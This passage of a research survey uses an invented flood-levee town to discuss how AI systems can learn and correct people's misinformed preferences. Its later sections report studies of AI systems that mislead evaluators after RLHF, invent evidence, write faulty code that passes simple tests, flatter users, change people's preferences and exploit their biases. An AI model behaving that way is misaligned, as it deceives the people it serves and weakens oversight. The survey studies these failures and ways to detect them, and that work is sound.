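So far, the levee in the invented town has stopped every flood. Suppose instead that the largest floods would get over the top, and that the chance of one is 0.2% a year, or 5.8% over 30 years. Suppose also that once the riverside looks safe, builders put up houses there that would otherwise have stood on higher ground. The property that a flood would ruin rises from $40m to $120m. (For simplicity, the new houses are there from the start.)

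| | No levee | Levee, no new houses | Levee, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood in the town | 26% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Damage if it floods | $40m | $40m | $120m |
| Expected damage | $10.4m | $2.3m | $7.0m |
| Cost of the levee | $0 | $6m | $6m |
| What the levee is worth | | $2.1m | −$2.6m |

The levee is worth building if the riverside stays as it is, but it becomes a mistake once the property at risk exceeds about $76m.

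Geographers call this the levee effect. Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that flood works can encourage people to settle where floods will later reach them. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, argued similarly that levees helped open low-lying land in New Orleans to housing. Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, modelled how people move closer to the river as levees make floods rarer and memories of flooding fade. These studies don't estimate how many houses the hypothetical official's own levee would attract. Towns also tend to build levees where they are already growing, so some of the houses behind a levee would have been built anyway.

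She could miss the levee effect because her causal model is wrong, for instance if she thinks builders ignore flood risk. Or her model could be right, but she hasn't worked out what it implies. She would agree that safe-looking land attracts builders, that more houses mean more damage, and that a big enough flood would go over the levee, but she has never considered these three facts together. A different official might work all this out and still imagine the result wrongly, by thinking that a flood does little more to a house than wet the carpets.

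The system can tell these cases apart by asking the official about one step at a time. If she denies that a levee would attract builders, the system should give her evidence about builders. If she accepts every step but is surprised by the total, it should show her the calculation. If the total doesn't surprise her either, the remaining possibility is that she has misjudged what living through the result would be like.

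The sociologist Robert Merton published an early classification of such failures in 1936. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists his sources of unanticipated consequences as ignorance, complexity, error, the pressing immediacy of interests, basic values, and public predictions. Ignorance and error can give the official a wrong model. Even if her model is right, complexity can stop her from following it. So can a pressing interest, such as an election she hopes to win by starting work in the spring, or a basic value, such as a conviction that the town must protect the riverside whatever happens next. Merton's list does not include outcomes that someone foresees but imagines wrongly.

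When a system publicly predicts the consequences of a choice, people can respond in ways that change those consequences. If the flood planner publishes a forecast that the levee will attract $80m of new houses, the council may ban building by the river, and the levee is again worth $2.1m. Developers might instead act on the forecast and buy the land early. The forecast should therefore include its assumptions about how people will respond, and the system should offer the levee with a building ban as a separate option.

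### Inferring how the teacher thinks actions work

Suppose the official also controls a gate that lowers the river. She believes that each turn of the wheel lowers the water by 10cm, but it really lowers it by 20cm. She orders five turns. A system that obeys will lower the river by a metre, and a system that learns from her order may conclude that she wanted a metre. If the system knows what she believes about the wheel, it can work out that she wanted 50cm and make two and a half turns.

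Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a system that does this:

1. Watch the person attempt tasks whose goals the system already knows.
2. Search for rules of cause and effect under which the person's actions would have been nearly the best available.
3. On a new task, use those rules to predict the result that the person expects from each action.
4. Take whichever action comes closest to producing that result in the real world.

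The second step assumes that people choose an action a in situation s with probability proportional to e^Q(s, a), where

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over every next situation s′.

T is the person's belief about what the action will lead to, R is the reward, V is the value of everything that follows, and γ is the weight on the future. Standard inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the environment's true rules and infers R, whereas Reddy and colleagues start with a known R and infer T.

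The system needs to see the official work toward different goals. If it has only seen her lower the river to a single mark, it can explain all her orders by supposing that she thinks every order brings the water to that mark. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person merely confuses one available action with another. This helped when the confusion was the same everywhere and had mixed effects when it varied from place to place.

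In one simulation, the user had to steer a dot to a target but wrongly believed there was no inertia, so the dot swung back and forth or flew out of bounds. The system correctly inferred this belief. In another, the system used the beliefs it had inferred to work out a simulated user's goals, which standard inverse reinforcement learning got wrong. A method that tried to learn goals and beliefs at the same time did much worse, as one might expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

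Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order. Without help, they played as though gravity were weaker than it was and often crashed. The system found that their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game, and translated their commands accordingly. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

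The players' actions may have looked better suited to the inferred slower game because they had a wrong model of the physics, or because they understood it but couldn't plan quickly enough. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the real rules may still plan with simpler ones. The difference hardly matters for landing a spacecraft, since the same help works in both cases. It would matter if a system had to decide whether to teach the official how the gate works or do her arithmetic for her.

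With help, the players also agreed more strongly that they intuitively understood the game's physics, though the physics was the same. The system made their commands have the effects they expected, so they had less reason to notice a mistake. If the system fails after helping an official with the gate for ten years, the official may still believe that each turn moves it 10cm.

The method works only if the user's goals are known, the system has accurate knowledge of the real rules, and the user's beliefs stay the same during observation. In the tests on continuous movement, it also searched over at most seven numbers describing the user's beliefs. A system can observe the official using the gate many times, and someone can record the level she was aiming for. But she will order only one levee, so for that decision the system has to ask her what she expects to happen.

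### When a learner treats a means as an end

A system can produce the result a teacher expects from her next action and still not give her what she wants. If the official tries to lower the river by 50cm only because she thinks this will keep the mill dry, the system can lower it by exactly 50cm and the mill can still flood.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine what happens when a learner gives a means some reward of its own. One might expect little harm, because rewarding useful steps should encourage the learner to take them. Their counterexample has three places and two actions, "move" and "stay":

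- The common place gives no reward. Each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability, ε.
- The means costs 1 for each step spent there. From here the learner can stay, or move on to the goal.
- The goal gives a large reward, M, and then sends the learner back to the common place.

Suppose ε is 1% and M is 100. The learner waits an average of 100 steps in the common place, then spends one step at the means and one at the goal, so a full round averages 102 steps. Now suppose its designers, or its training, wrongly give the means a reward of 5 instead of −1.

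| Policy | Reward per step as the learner counts it | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round to the goal | (100 + 5) / 102 = 1.03 | (100 − 1) / 102 = 0.97 |
| Reach the means and stay there | 5 | −1 |

The learner stays at the means forever, which is the worst thing it could do by the true measure. A much smaller error would have the same effect. With these figures, any reward above about 1 for the means is enough when the reward for the goal is 100.

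Marklund and colleagues express the error as a blend:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value,

where the value of a place includes the rewards it leads to, measured against the average. (Multiplying the learned reward by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference.) The means has a high value because it is one step from the goal. They prove that however small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, the learner will end up at the means if M is large enough and ε small enough. For the figures above, β has to be just over 2%.

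Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions behind this. Some places give a high reward but the learner can't visit them often, and others have a high value and allow frequent visits but give rewards well below average. The theorem covers only the three-place example, and they expect their definition of a blend to be too strict for most real cases. But the conditions are easy to find outside the example. The invented town can finish its levee only once, but inspectors can pass sections of a half-built levee repeatedly. If the official has always given good ratings to reports of passed inspections, a system that learned to value inspections for their own sake would have a reason never to finish the levee.

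Ordinary reward learning can produce the blend even when nobody chooses carelessly. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same starting place and prefer the step that leaves them better placed for the future. The standard method assumes they are comparing immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data covering all the places, the method learns the value of each place and incorrectly treats it as the reward, so β is 1. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

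An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) seems to show the effect. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, and a video shows the learned reward rising as it climbed. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer, until they recover. A system that learned to value the one-minute successes could keep repeating that step indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming.

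Like a system that has recorded "dislikes levees" as a basic goal, such a learner won't change its plan when it learns of a consequence that the teacher missed.

One fix is to estimate the value of a clip's final position separately from the rewards during the clip, as Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return does. Another method, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), lets designers reward progress without changing which policy is best. In the simplest version, the learner gains points for moving closer to the goal and loses the same number for moving back. Staying in a position that is only a means to the goal then earns nothing extra, and the gains and losses from going in circles cancel out.

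Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, suggests that a system should also keep learning about rewards while it acts, and ask questions when a mistake could be serious. His example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" This would work because the genie names a consequence, and Midas can answer without describing everything he values.

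### Collecting ratings after the results

Most raters judge an AI system's advice before they see its results, so their ratings depend partly on the results they expect, and the advice itself can shape that expectation. If a shopping assistant wrongly tells a customer that a television has the feature she wants, she will be pleased until she takes it home and finds the feature missing. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings rewards false optimism. A rater may see every word of the advice and still predict its results wrongly, so this problem differs from that of raters who can't see what a system did.

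Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters a result first:

1. A customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A second model, called the world model, simulates what follows, such as whether the television has the feature.
3. The rater sees the conversation and the result, and compares them with another conversation and its result.
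4. Training proceeds as usual on these comparisons.

The world model must not base its prediction on what the assistant told the customer. The prediction may still be wrong, but the assistant then can't improve the simulated result by making a false claim.

Liang and colleagues tested this with advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the assistant could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the required feature. Otherwise it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. One language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, the raters and the world model, and provided 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

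Training a small assistant, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the purchases scored −0.71. Training on ratings given with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the purchase score to 0.18. When the assistant also served as its own world model, its simulations were less accurate, but the purchases still scored 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of another small assistant, Llama-3-8B. The participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, which measured regret.

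| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both assistants before they knew the result, so a developer could not have used immediate ratings to tell which one gave better advice.

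In this study, a language model provided the training ratings, and people judged the finished assistants. To check the ratings, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model's preference every time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and judging whether a television has a given feature is easy. People who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the assistant wrongly discouraged from buying a suitable product wouldn't have learned of the mistake.

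The length of the simulation matters more for a levee than for a television. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation covers N steps after the decision, the consequences it leaves out can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two options. If each step is a year and γ is 0.95, a ten-year simulation leaves out up to 57% of that difference, and a 30-year simulation leaves out up to 20%. If builders take 15 years to fill the riverside with houses, an official who sees only the first ten years will see a dry town but not the filled riverside.

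A single simulated future can also mislead her. Without a levee, 74% of the simulated futures contain no flood, so her rating may depend on which future she happens to see. Even if the system shows her ten futures with the levee, there is a 55% chance that none includes a flood that gets over it. She would learn more from a summary showing that the town floods in about 26 of 100 futures without the levee and about 6 of 100 with it, along with the damage in each case.

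A simulation can't show consequences that its world model leaves out. If the model omits the levee effect, 30 simulated years will show the official a levee and an unchanged riverside, and she will become more confident in her mistake. Keeping the world model separate from the advice removes the incentive to mislead her, but it doesn't add missing causes to the model. Liang and colleagues say that long chains of cause and effect will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

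### Outcomes that people foresee but imagine wrongly

A simulation can show the official a concrete wall along the river, but she still has to predict how she would feel living beside it. Psychologists call such a prediction an affective forecast. The best-known finding about these forecasts is the impact bias, a tendency to expect events to affect one's feelings more strongly, or for longer, than they do.

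Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked university teachers about tenure, a permanent post. Those still waiting for a decision expected that being refused tenure would leave them much less happy for years than being granted it. But among those who had received a decision in the previous five years, teachers who were refused tenure reported being about as happy as those who were granted it. People may overlook how well they will come to terms with a disappointment, or they may concentrate on the event and forget the rest of their lives. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, found that students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with life, though both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. Asking about California brings the weather to mind, but people who live there spend most of their time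 thinking about other things.

Later work has disputed the size of the bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that many studies compared answers to two different questions. People predicting how they would feel "in general" after an event took the question to be about the event, while people reporting their feelings afterwards took it to be about life as a whole. When the questions matched, people predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, replied that the bias also appears in studies where this misreading can't explain it. A value learner can reasonably treat the bias as real but shouldn't apply a fixed discount to every prediction of misery. People also don't get used to everything. Lucas (2007) found that long-term disability was associated with a lasting fall in life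 satisfaction.

Suppose the invented official values the open river at $5m, and with a building ban the levee is worth $2.1m to her before she counts the lost view. Subtracting the $5m makes the levee worth −$2.9m to her. When the system asks about the $5m, she explains that $3m of it reflects her belief that residents will be miserable behind a wall for decades, and $2m reflects her wish for the town to stay open to its river. If the misery would soon fade, most of the $3m rests on a bad forecast, and the levee could be worth up to $0.1m to her. The other $2m doesn't depend on how anyone will feel, so the system has no reason to reduce it. Contented residents wouldn't show that she was wrong to want an open river, just as Fred's contentment wouldn't show that he got his diamond.

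The system could help her by asking people who already live behind a levee. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009), women predicted how much they would enjoy a short date with a particular man. They predicted more accurately from the rating of one other woman who had met him than from his profile and photograph, though most expected the profile to be more useful. The system should ask residents some years after construction, and ask specifically about the wall. It should also try to reach people who moved away, since those who hated the wall most may have left.

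### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

Some outcomes may be impossible to imagine accurately, however good the simulation. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that certain experiences teach people something they could not learn any other way, and change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. A person who hasn't done it doesn't know what it will be like for her, so on Paul's account she can't assign it a value and compare it with remaining childless. Reports from parents don't solve this, because relying on them would replace her own judgement about her life with other people's experience. Paul proposes that she decide instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

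Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can form reasonable expectations about an experience without knowing what it is like. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats ignorance of one's future values as another kind of uncertainty. Suppose the invented town is considering a move to the hill. The official rates life by the river at 3. She would rate life on the hill at 10 if she came to like it and −5 if she didn't, and 60% of people similar to her come to like it. The move is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 to her, slightly more than staying.

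The weak point in this sum is the scale, because the 10 and the 3 come from people with different tastes and there is again no neutral standard for comparing them. Pettigrew responds by giving weight to a person's past, present and future values, but people may reasonably disagree about the weights. Paul's argument is strongest on this problem of scale and much weaker when applied to the levee example.

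For a choice like the move, a value learner shouldn't treat a prediction that the official will be glad afterwards as her informed preference, because people who stayed by the river might be equally glad that they stayed. The system can tell her what share of people took to hill life, describe what they found hard, and look for ways to make the choice easier to reverse. The town could rent a few houses on the hill for a year before anyone sells a home by the river. A year might not be long enough to change what the tenants value, but it would show them more about the hill than a simulation could.

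## Informing the teacher without steering the answer

Suppose the official in the invented town talks to the planning system for an hour and then orders the levee she had refused. She may have learned that a flood would do $40m of damage, not $15m, or she may have given way to a fluent system that produced more arguments than she could check. Her new answer is the same either way. If she gave way, the system steered her, meaning it changed her answer without improving her understanding of the choice.

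Every correction that works by informing the teacher risks steering her answer. The system has to present facts, explanations, new options and simulated futures in some order and wording, and both can affect her answer.

### Why a convincing argument may be invalid

Soares accepts that an argument is often valid if it persuades smart, sceptical people. But he thinks this may not hold when a very capable system searches for whatever arguments will persuade people.

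Suppose, for example, that the official accepts 80% of the valid arguments she hears and 10% of the invalid ones. If half of her colleagues' arguments are valid, then 0.40/0.45, or 89%, of the arguments that convince her are valid. Now suppose a system searches 1,000 possible arguments for the levee, of which only 10 are valid, and keeps those that would convince her. It keeps 8 valid arguments and 99 invalid ones, so only 7% of the arguments it keeps are valid. Her judgement is as good as before, but the search has found many more invalid arguments that convince her.

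Soares is most worried about systems that look for moral arguments people would approve of afterwards. Such a search might find arguments that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. Designers could tell the system to use only valid arguments, but they would need a definition of a valid moral argument, which nobody has. They could also show each argument to a person and ask whether it is valid. But if an argument is invalid but extremely persuasive, the person will probably call it valid, and the system will learn from a wrong answer.

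The official therefore can't certify an argument that has just convinced her. Someone who hasn't heard the whole argument can still check parts of it, such as the damage figure or the cost of the levee. This works less well for moral arguments, which have fewer parts that anyone can look up.

### When a system can change what the teacher wants

A system that tries to satisfy its teacher can do so by changing the world or by changing the teacher. Soares points out that if the system scores outcomes by the teacher's preferences, a plan that makes those preferences easier to satisfy may score very well.

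Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this into a formal model. Standard models score every result with one fixed reward function. Theirs adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge a result, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both the situation s and the person:

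T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone, which scores 0. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans over three steps, because the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the original one. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

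Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the system is rewarded for some kinds of influence immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click right away, although users later lose trust in the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets for the system to optimize.

| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
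| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | The system can use any means that leaves a satisfied judge |
| The person's at the start | A therapy chatbot keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user once endorsed |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system gives up on helping the person do better than that |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on changing how their views develop | The system can often do nothing |
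| The person's reaction to the next step only | Clickbait still pays |
| That of one version of the person whom the designers trust | The designers have to pick the version |
| That of every version of the person | If the versions disagree, the system may have to do nothing |

They place standard RLHF closest to the judgement at the end, because raters compare answers after reading them. An answer that persuades the rater to favour it scores as well as one that is actually better. They conclude that all eight targets either encourage undesirable influence or make the system too cautious.

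The model also can't distinguish informing from manipulating. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. The official's scores for the levee might likewise rise from very low to very high either because she learned the true damage or because the system frightened her. Telling which happened requires evidence about how she changed her mind, as well as her preferences before and after.

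### Knowing someone's weaknesses

A system needs information about a teacher's mistakes to correct them, and the same information would help it exploit her. Gorman and Armstrong argue that information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous for a system to have than information about their values. With only information about their values, a system has to offer people something they want, whereas it can achieve its goals without giving them anything if it has only information about their weaknesses.

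They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that wants a user to finish a video, whether or not the user benefits. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos. The distance between the video and the user's tastes is Δ_R, and the distance between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the tricks that work on this user is Δ_p. The user finishes the video with probability

e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

and gains 10 − 100Δ_R² from watching it, compared with doing something else.

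Suppose one video suits the user well (Δ_R² = 0.05) but has few tricks that work on them (Δ_p² = 0.6). They finish it with probability 0.52 and gain 5. A second video suits them less well (Δ_R² = 0.15) but has more tricks that work on them (Δ_p² = 0.1). They finish it with probability 0.78 and lose 5. A recommender that chooses the video most likely to be finished will pick the second, even though it harms the user.

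Across 150 simulated users, a recommender designed to maximize completed views and given full information about the users got them to finish about 77% of videos, but they lost an average of 2.4 in value per video. With a recommender that always picked the video they would value most, they finished 46% and gained about 3 per video. Of the recommenders designed to maximize completed views, the one that started with information only about users' values did the least harm, but the harm grew as it learned their weaknesses. One that started with information only about their weaknesses exploited them immediately. These results illustrate the argument more than they test it, because Gorman and Armstrong built the model so that tricks would never benefit the user.

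They recommend that systems learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases and then deducing values from behaviour. A system that corrects misinformed preferences can't fully follow this advice. But its designers could separate learning about a person's biases from choosing what to show them, so that the part that discovers that photographs easily frighten the official doesn't also choose which ones she sees.

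### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

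| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | How much further AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6p and AI by 21.3p.

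The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also couldn't tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

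The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, and a planning system might have no such aim. But if it tries to be thorough and gives the official 37 facts in 14 minutes, it may still sway her by the number of facts. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the changes that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate, so developers can't assume that a more convincing system is better informed. One form of extra training raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without a clear effect on persuasion.

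### Training on approval

RLHF could produce a persuasive system even if nobody asks for one, because raters may approve of an answer that only sounds right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with questions about long passages and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, or ten minutes to judge a program.

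RLHF raised evaluators' approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the work more correct. For the passages, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

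Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score an answer only on how it sounded. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with a newer model, full passages and some other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as rewards rose. It also didn't fall when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

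Wen's team defends the set-up in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They write that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that real evaluators often have no time to check a long source. Their critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

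The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when neither the system nor its judge has the information to recognise a right answer. Training can then reward little except sounding right, and something similar may happen when a system learns from a misinformed teacher.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they need evidence from another source. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on an always-right AI assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the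 always-right one 38%, and the researchers count the two as equally persuasive. The questions were hard (average accuracy was 47% in a trial where guessing would give 50%), so people had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. An official who has never seen a flood similarly has little knowledge for checking advice about floods.

### Flattery

In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattering the listener was the strategy most associated with success. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its users at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed. It also cites evidence that people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their views, and rated those models as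 less biased.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how flattery from an AI system affects people's judgement of conflicts. On the study's rating scales, flattery raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.53 points. It also raised their trust in the system and their intention to use it again. A teacher may therefore rate a system's advice highly because it agrees with her.

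*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tests models for flattery with 1,591 pairs of moral scenarios, each made up of an original story and a flipped version. The test counts how often a model clears the user of blame in both. An assistant with no special instructions did so in 25% of pairs, a strongly flattering version in 63%, and even a version designed to be objective in 19%.

A designer could test the flood planner in the same way, by telling one copy that the official opposes the levee and another that she supports it. If each copy tells her she is right, the planner is flattering her. Comparing her answers before and after the conversation wouldn't reveal this, because flattery can leave a mistaken preference unchanged.

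### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Ideally, each side exposes the other's false claims, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. In the invented town, one model might argue for the levee and the other for the open river. If the first exaggerates the damage, the second has a reason to show the official the real figure.

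*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) both report experiments that favour debate. Both used questions about long passages from the same collection as Wen's team. The judges in Khan's study couldn't read the whole passage, but Chandna and colleagues point out that these judges had other information to help them check an argument. Debate may therefore work much less well for judges who can't check anything.

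The official's choice also differs from these tasks. Researchers can count how often the judge answers a question about a passage correctly, but they have no correct answer to compare with the value the official puts on an open river. Evidence that debate helps judges find facts supports using it to estimate the odds of a flood and the damage it would do, but not to decide between the levee and the view.

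Debaters can also miss the same things. If both use river records from before the new dam, neither will correct the estimated 1% yearly chance of a flood, and if the rules allow only two plans, neither has a reason to suggest the wetland. Making more claims seems to persuade people whether or not the claims are true, so both sides should have the same word limit.

A model that replaces the human judge can also be swayed by bad arguments. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a rebuttal that contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. They resisted rebuttals more often when their original answer was right. But casual, confident objections were the most persuasive, with a success rate of 84.5%, and led to both good and bad changes.

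### A procedure for detecting steering

The planning system, or someone auditing it, can record the official's first answer and then take five steps:

1. Write down which facts the system will show her, before the conversation starts.
2. Show her the strongest case for each option, at equal length.
3. Try different orders and wordings.
4. Have a second source check the claims and explain the choice independently.
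5. Ask her again after a delay.

Each step can reveal some kinds of steering and miss others.

| Step | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the facts | Extra claims that the system adds because she is wavering | A one-sided list, or slanted wording |
| Show both cases | Important objections that the system had left out | Errors and missing options common to both cases |
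| Vary the presentation | An answer that depends on order or wording | A false claim that appears in every version |
| Use a second source | False claims, and trust in one particular speaker | Errors that both sources share |
| Ask again later | Pressure or flattery whose effect fades | Influence that lasts |

For the levee, the list might contain only the 26% chance of a flood over 30 years, the $40m of damage, the $6m cost and the loss of the view. Somebody other than the system should approve the list, since whoever writes it can also slant it. Patient decision aids are similar in that their makers settle the content before they meet the patient. If the official asks about something else, the system should answer and record the addition so that an auditor can see what might have influenced her.

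Varying the presentation is difficult with one teacher, because once the official has seen the flood map, the system can't find out what she would have said if she had seen the river view first. It can test the presentation on other people instead. Suppose 100 residents see the damage first and 62 of them want the levee, while 100 others see the view first and 45 want it. The gap is 17 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 14, so the order probably affects their answers. That is a good reason to show the official both versions before she decides, though it doesn't prove that the order would affect her answer.

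The second source should be as independent as possible. A local engineer may know about the new dam when two AI systems trained on the same records both miss it. If the second source is a model, *Challenging the Evaluator* suggests asking it to evaluate the claims in a new session, because models change their answers too easily when a user challenges them in conversation. The official also needs a way to judge the sources. Floods are too rare to provide quick feedback, but she can compare each source's old forecasts for other towns with what happened there, which is a form of hindsight feedback.

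The delay matters because much persuasion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the experiments on opinions. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

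A change of mind can fade because the teacher forgot the facts, even if nobody steered her. If the official has gone back to refusing the levee, the system should ask how much damage she expects. If she says $15m, she has forgotten the correction and needs a reminder. If she remembers the $40m and still refuses, something else about the first conversation may have persuaded her at the time, or she may have since thought more about the river. A lasting change doesn't prove that the argument was good. Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect some of the AI's effect months later, although accurate and inaccurate claims had been about equally persuasive.

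### Whether any presentation is neutral

An obvious objection to this procedure is that it has no neutral presentation to compare with. Something has to come first, and every wording emphasises something. Gorman and Armstrong note that even irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented can influence people. Soares similarly argues that a designer can't simply forbid a system to affect its teacher, because any question it asks will affect her in some way. Saying nothing doesn't help either, because the official would still have her false damage figure.

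This is a good argument against claims of perfect neutrality, but some presentations are still worse than others by the teacher's own standards. Before it tells the official anything, the system can ask whether she would want to know if her damage figure were wrong, and whether she would want it to pick the photographs that people like her find hardest to resist. She will probably say yes to the correction and no to the photographs, and the system can follow those answers without a theory of neutrality. It has to ask in advance because, if the photographs persuade her, she may approve of them afterwards.

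Carroll and colleagues formalise this idea by calling a system's behaviour unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about would like it at least as much as having the system do nothing. This rule is too strict for deciding whether to build the levee, because the official's misinformed self, who thinks a flood would do only $15m of damage, could veto it. The rule works better for choosing how to inform her. Her misinformed self and the later self who wants the levee could both agree that she should see the damage estimates, together with their source and the case for the river.

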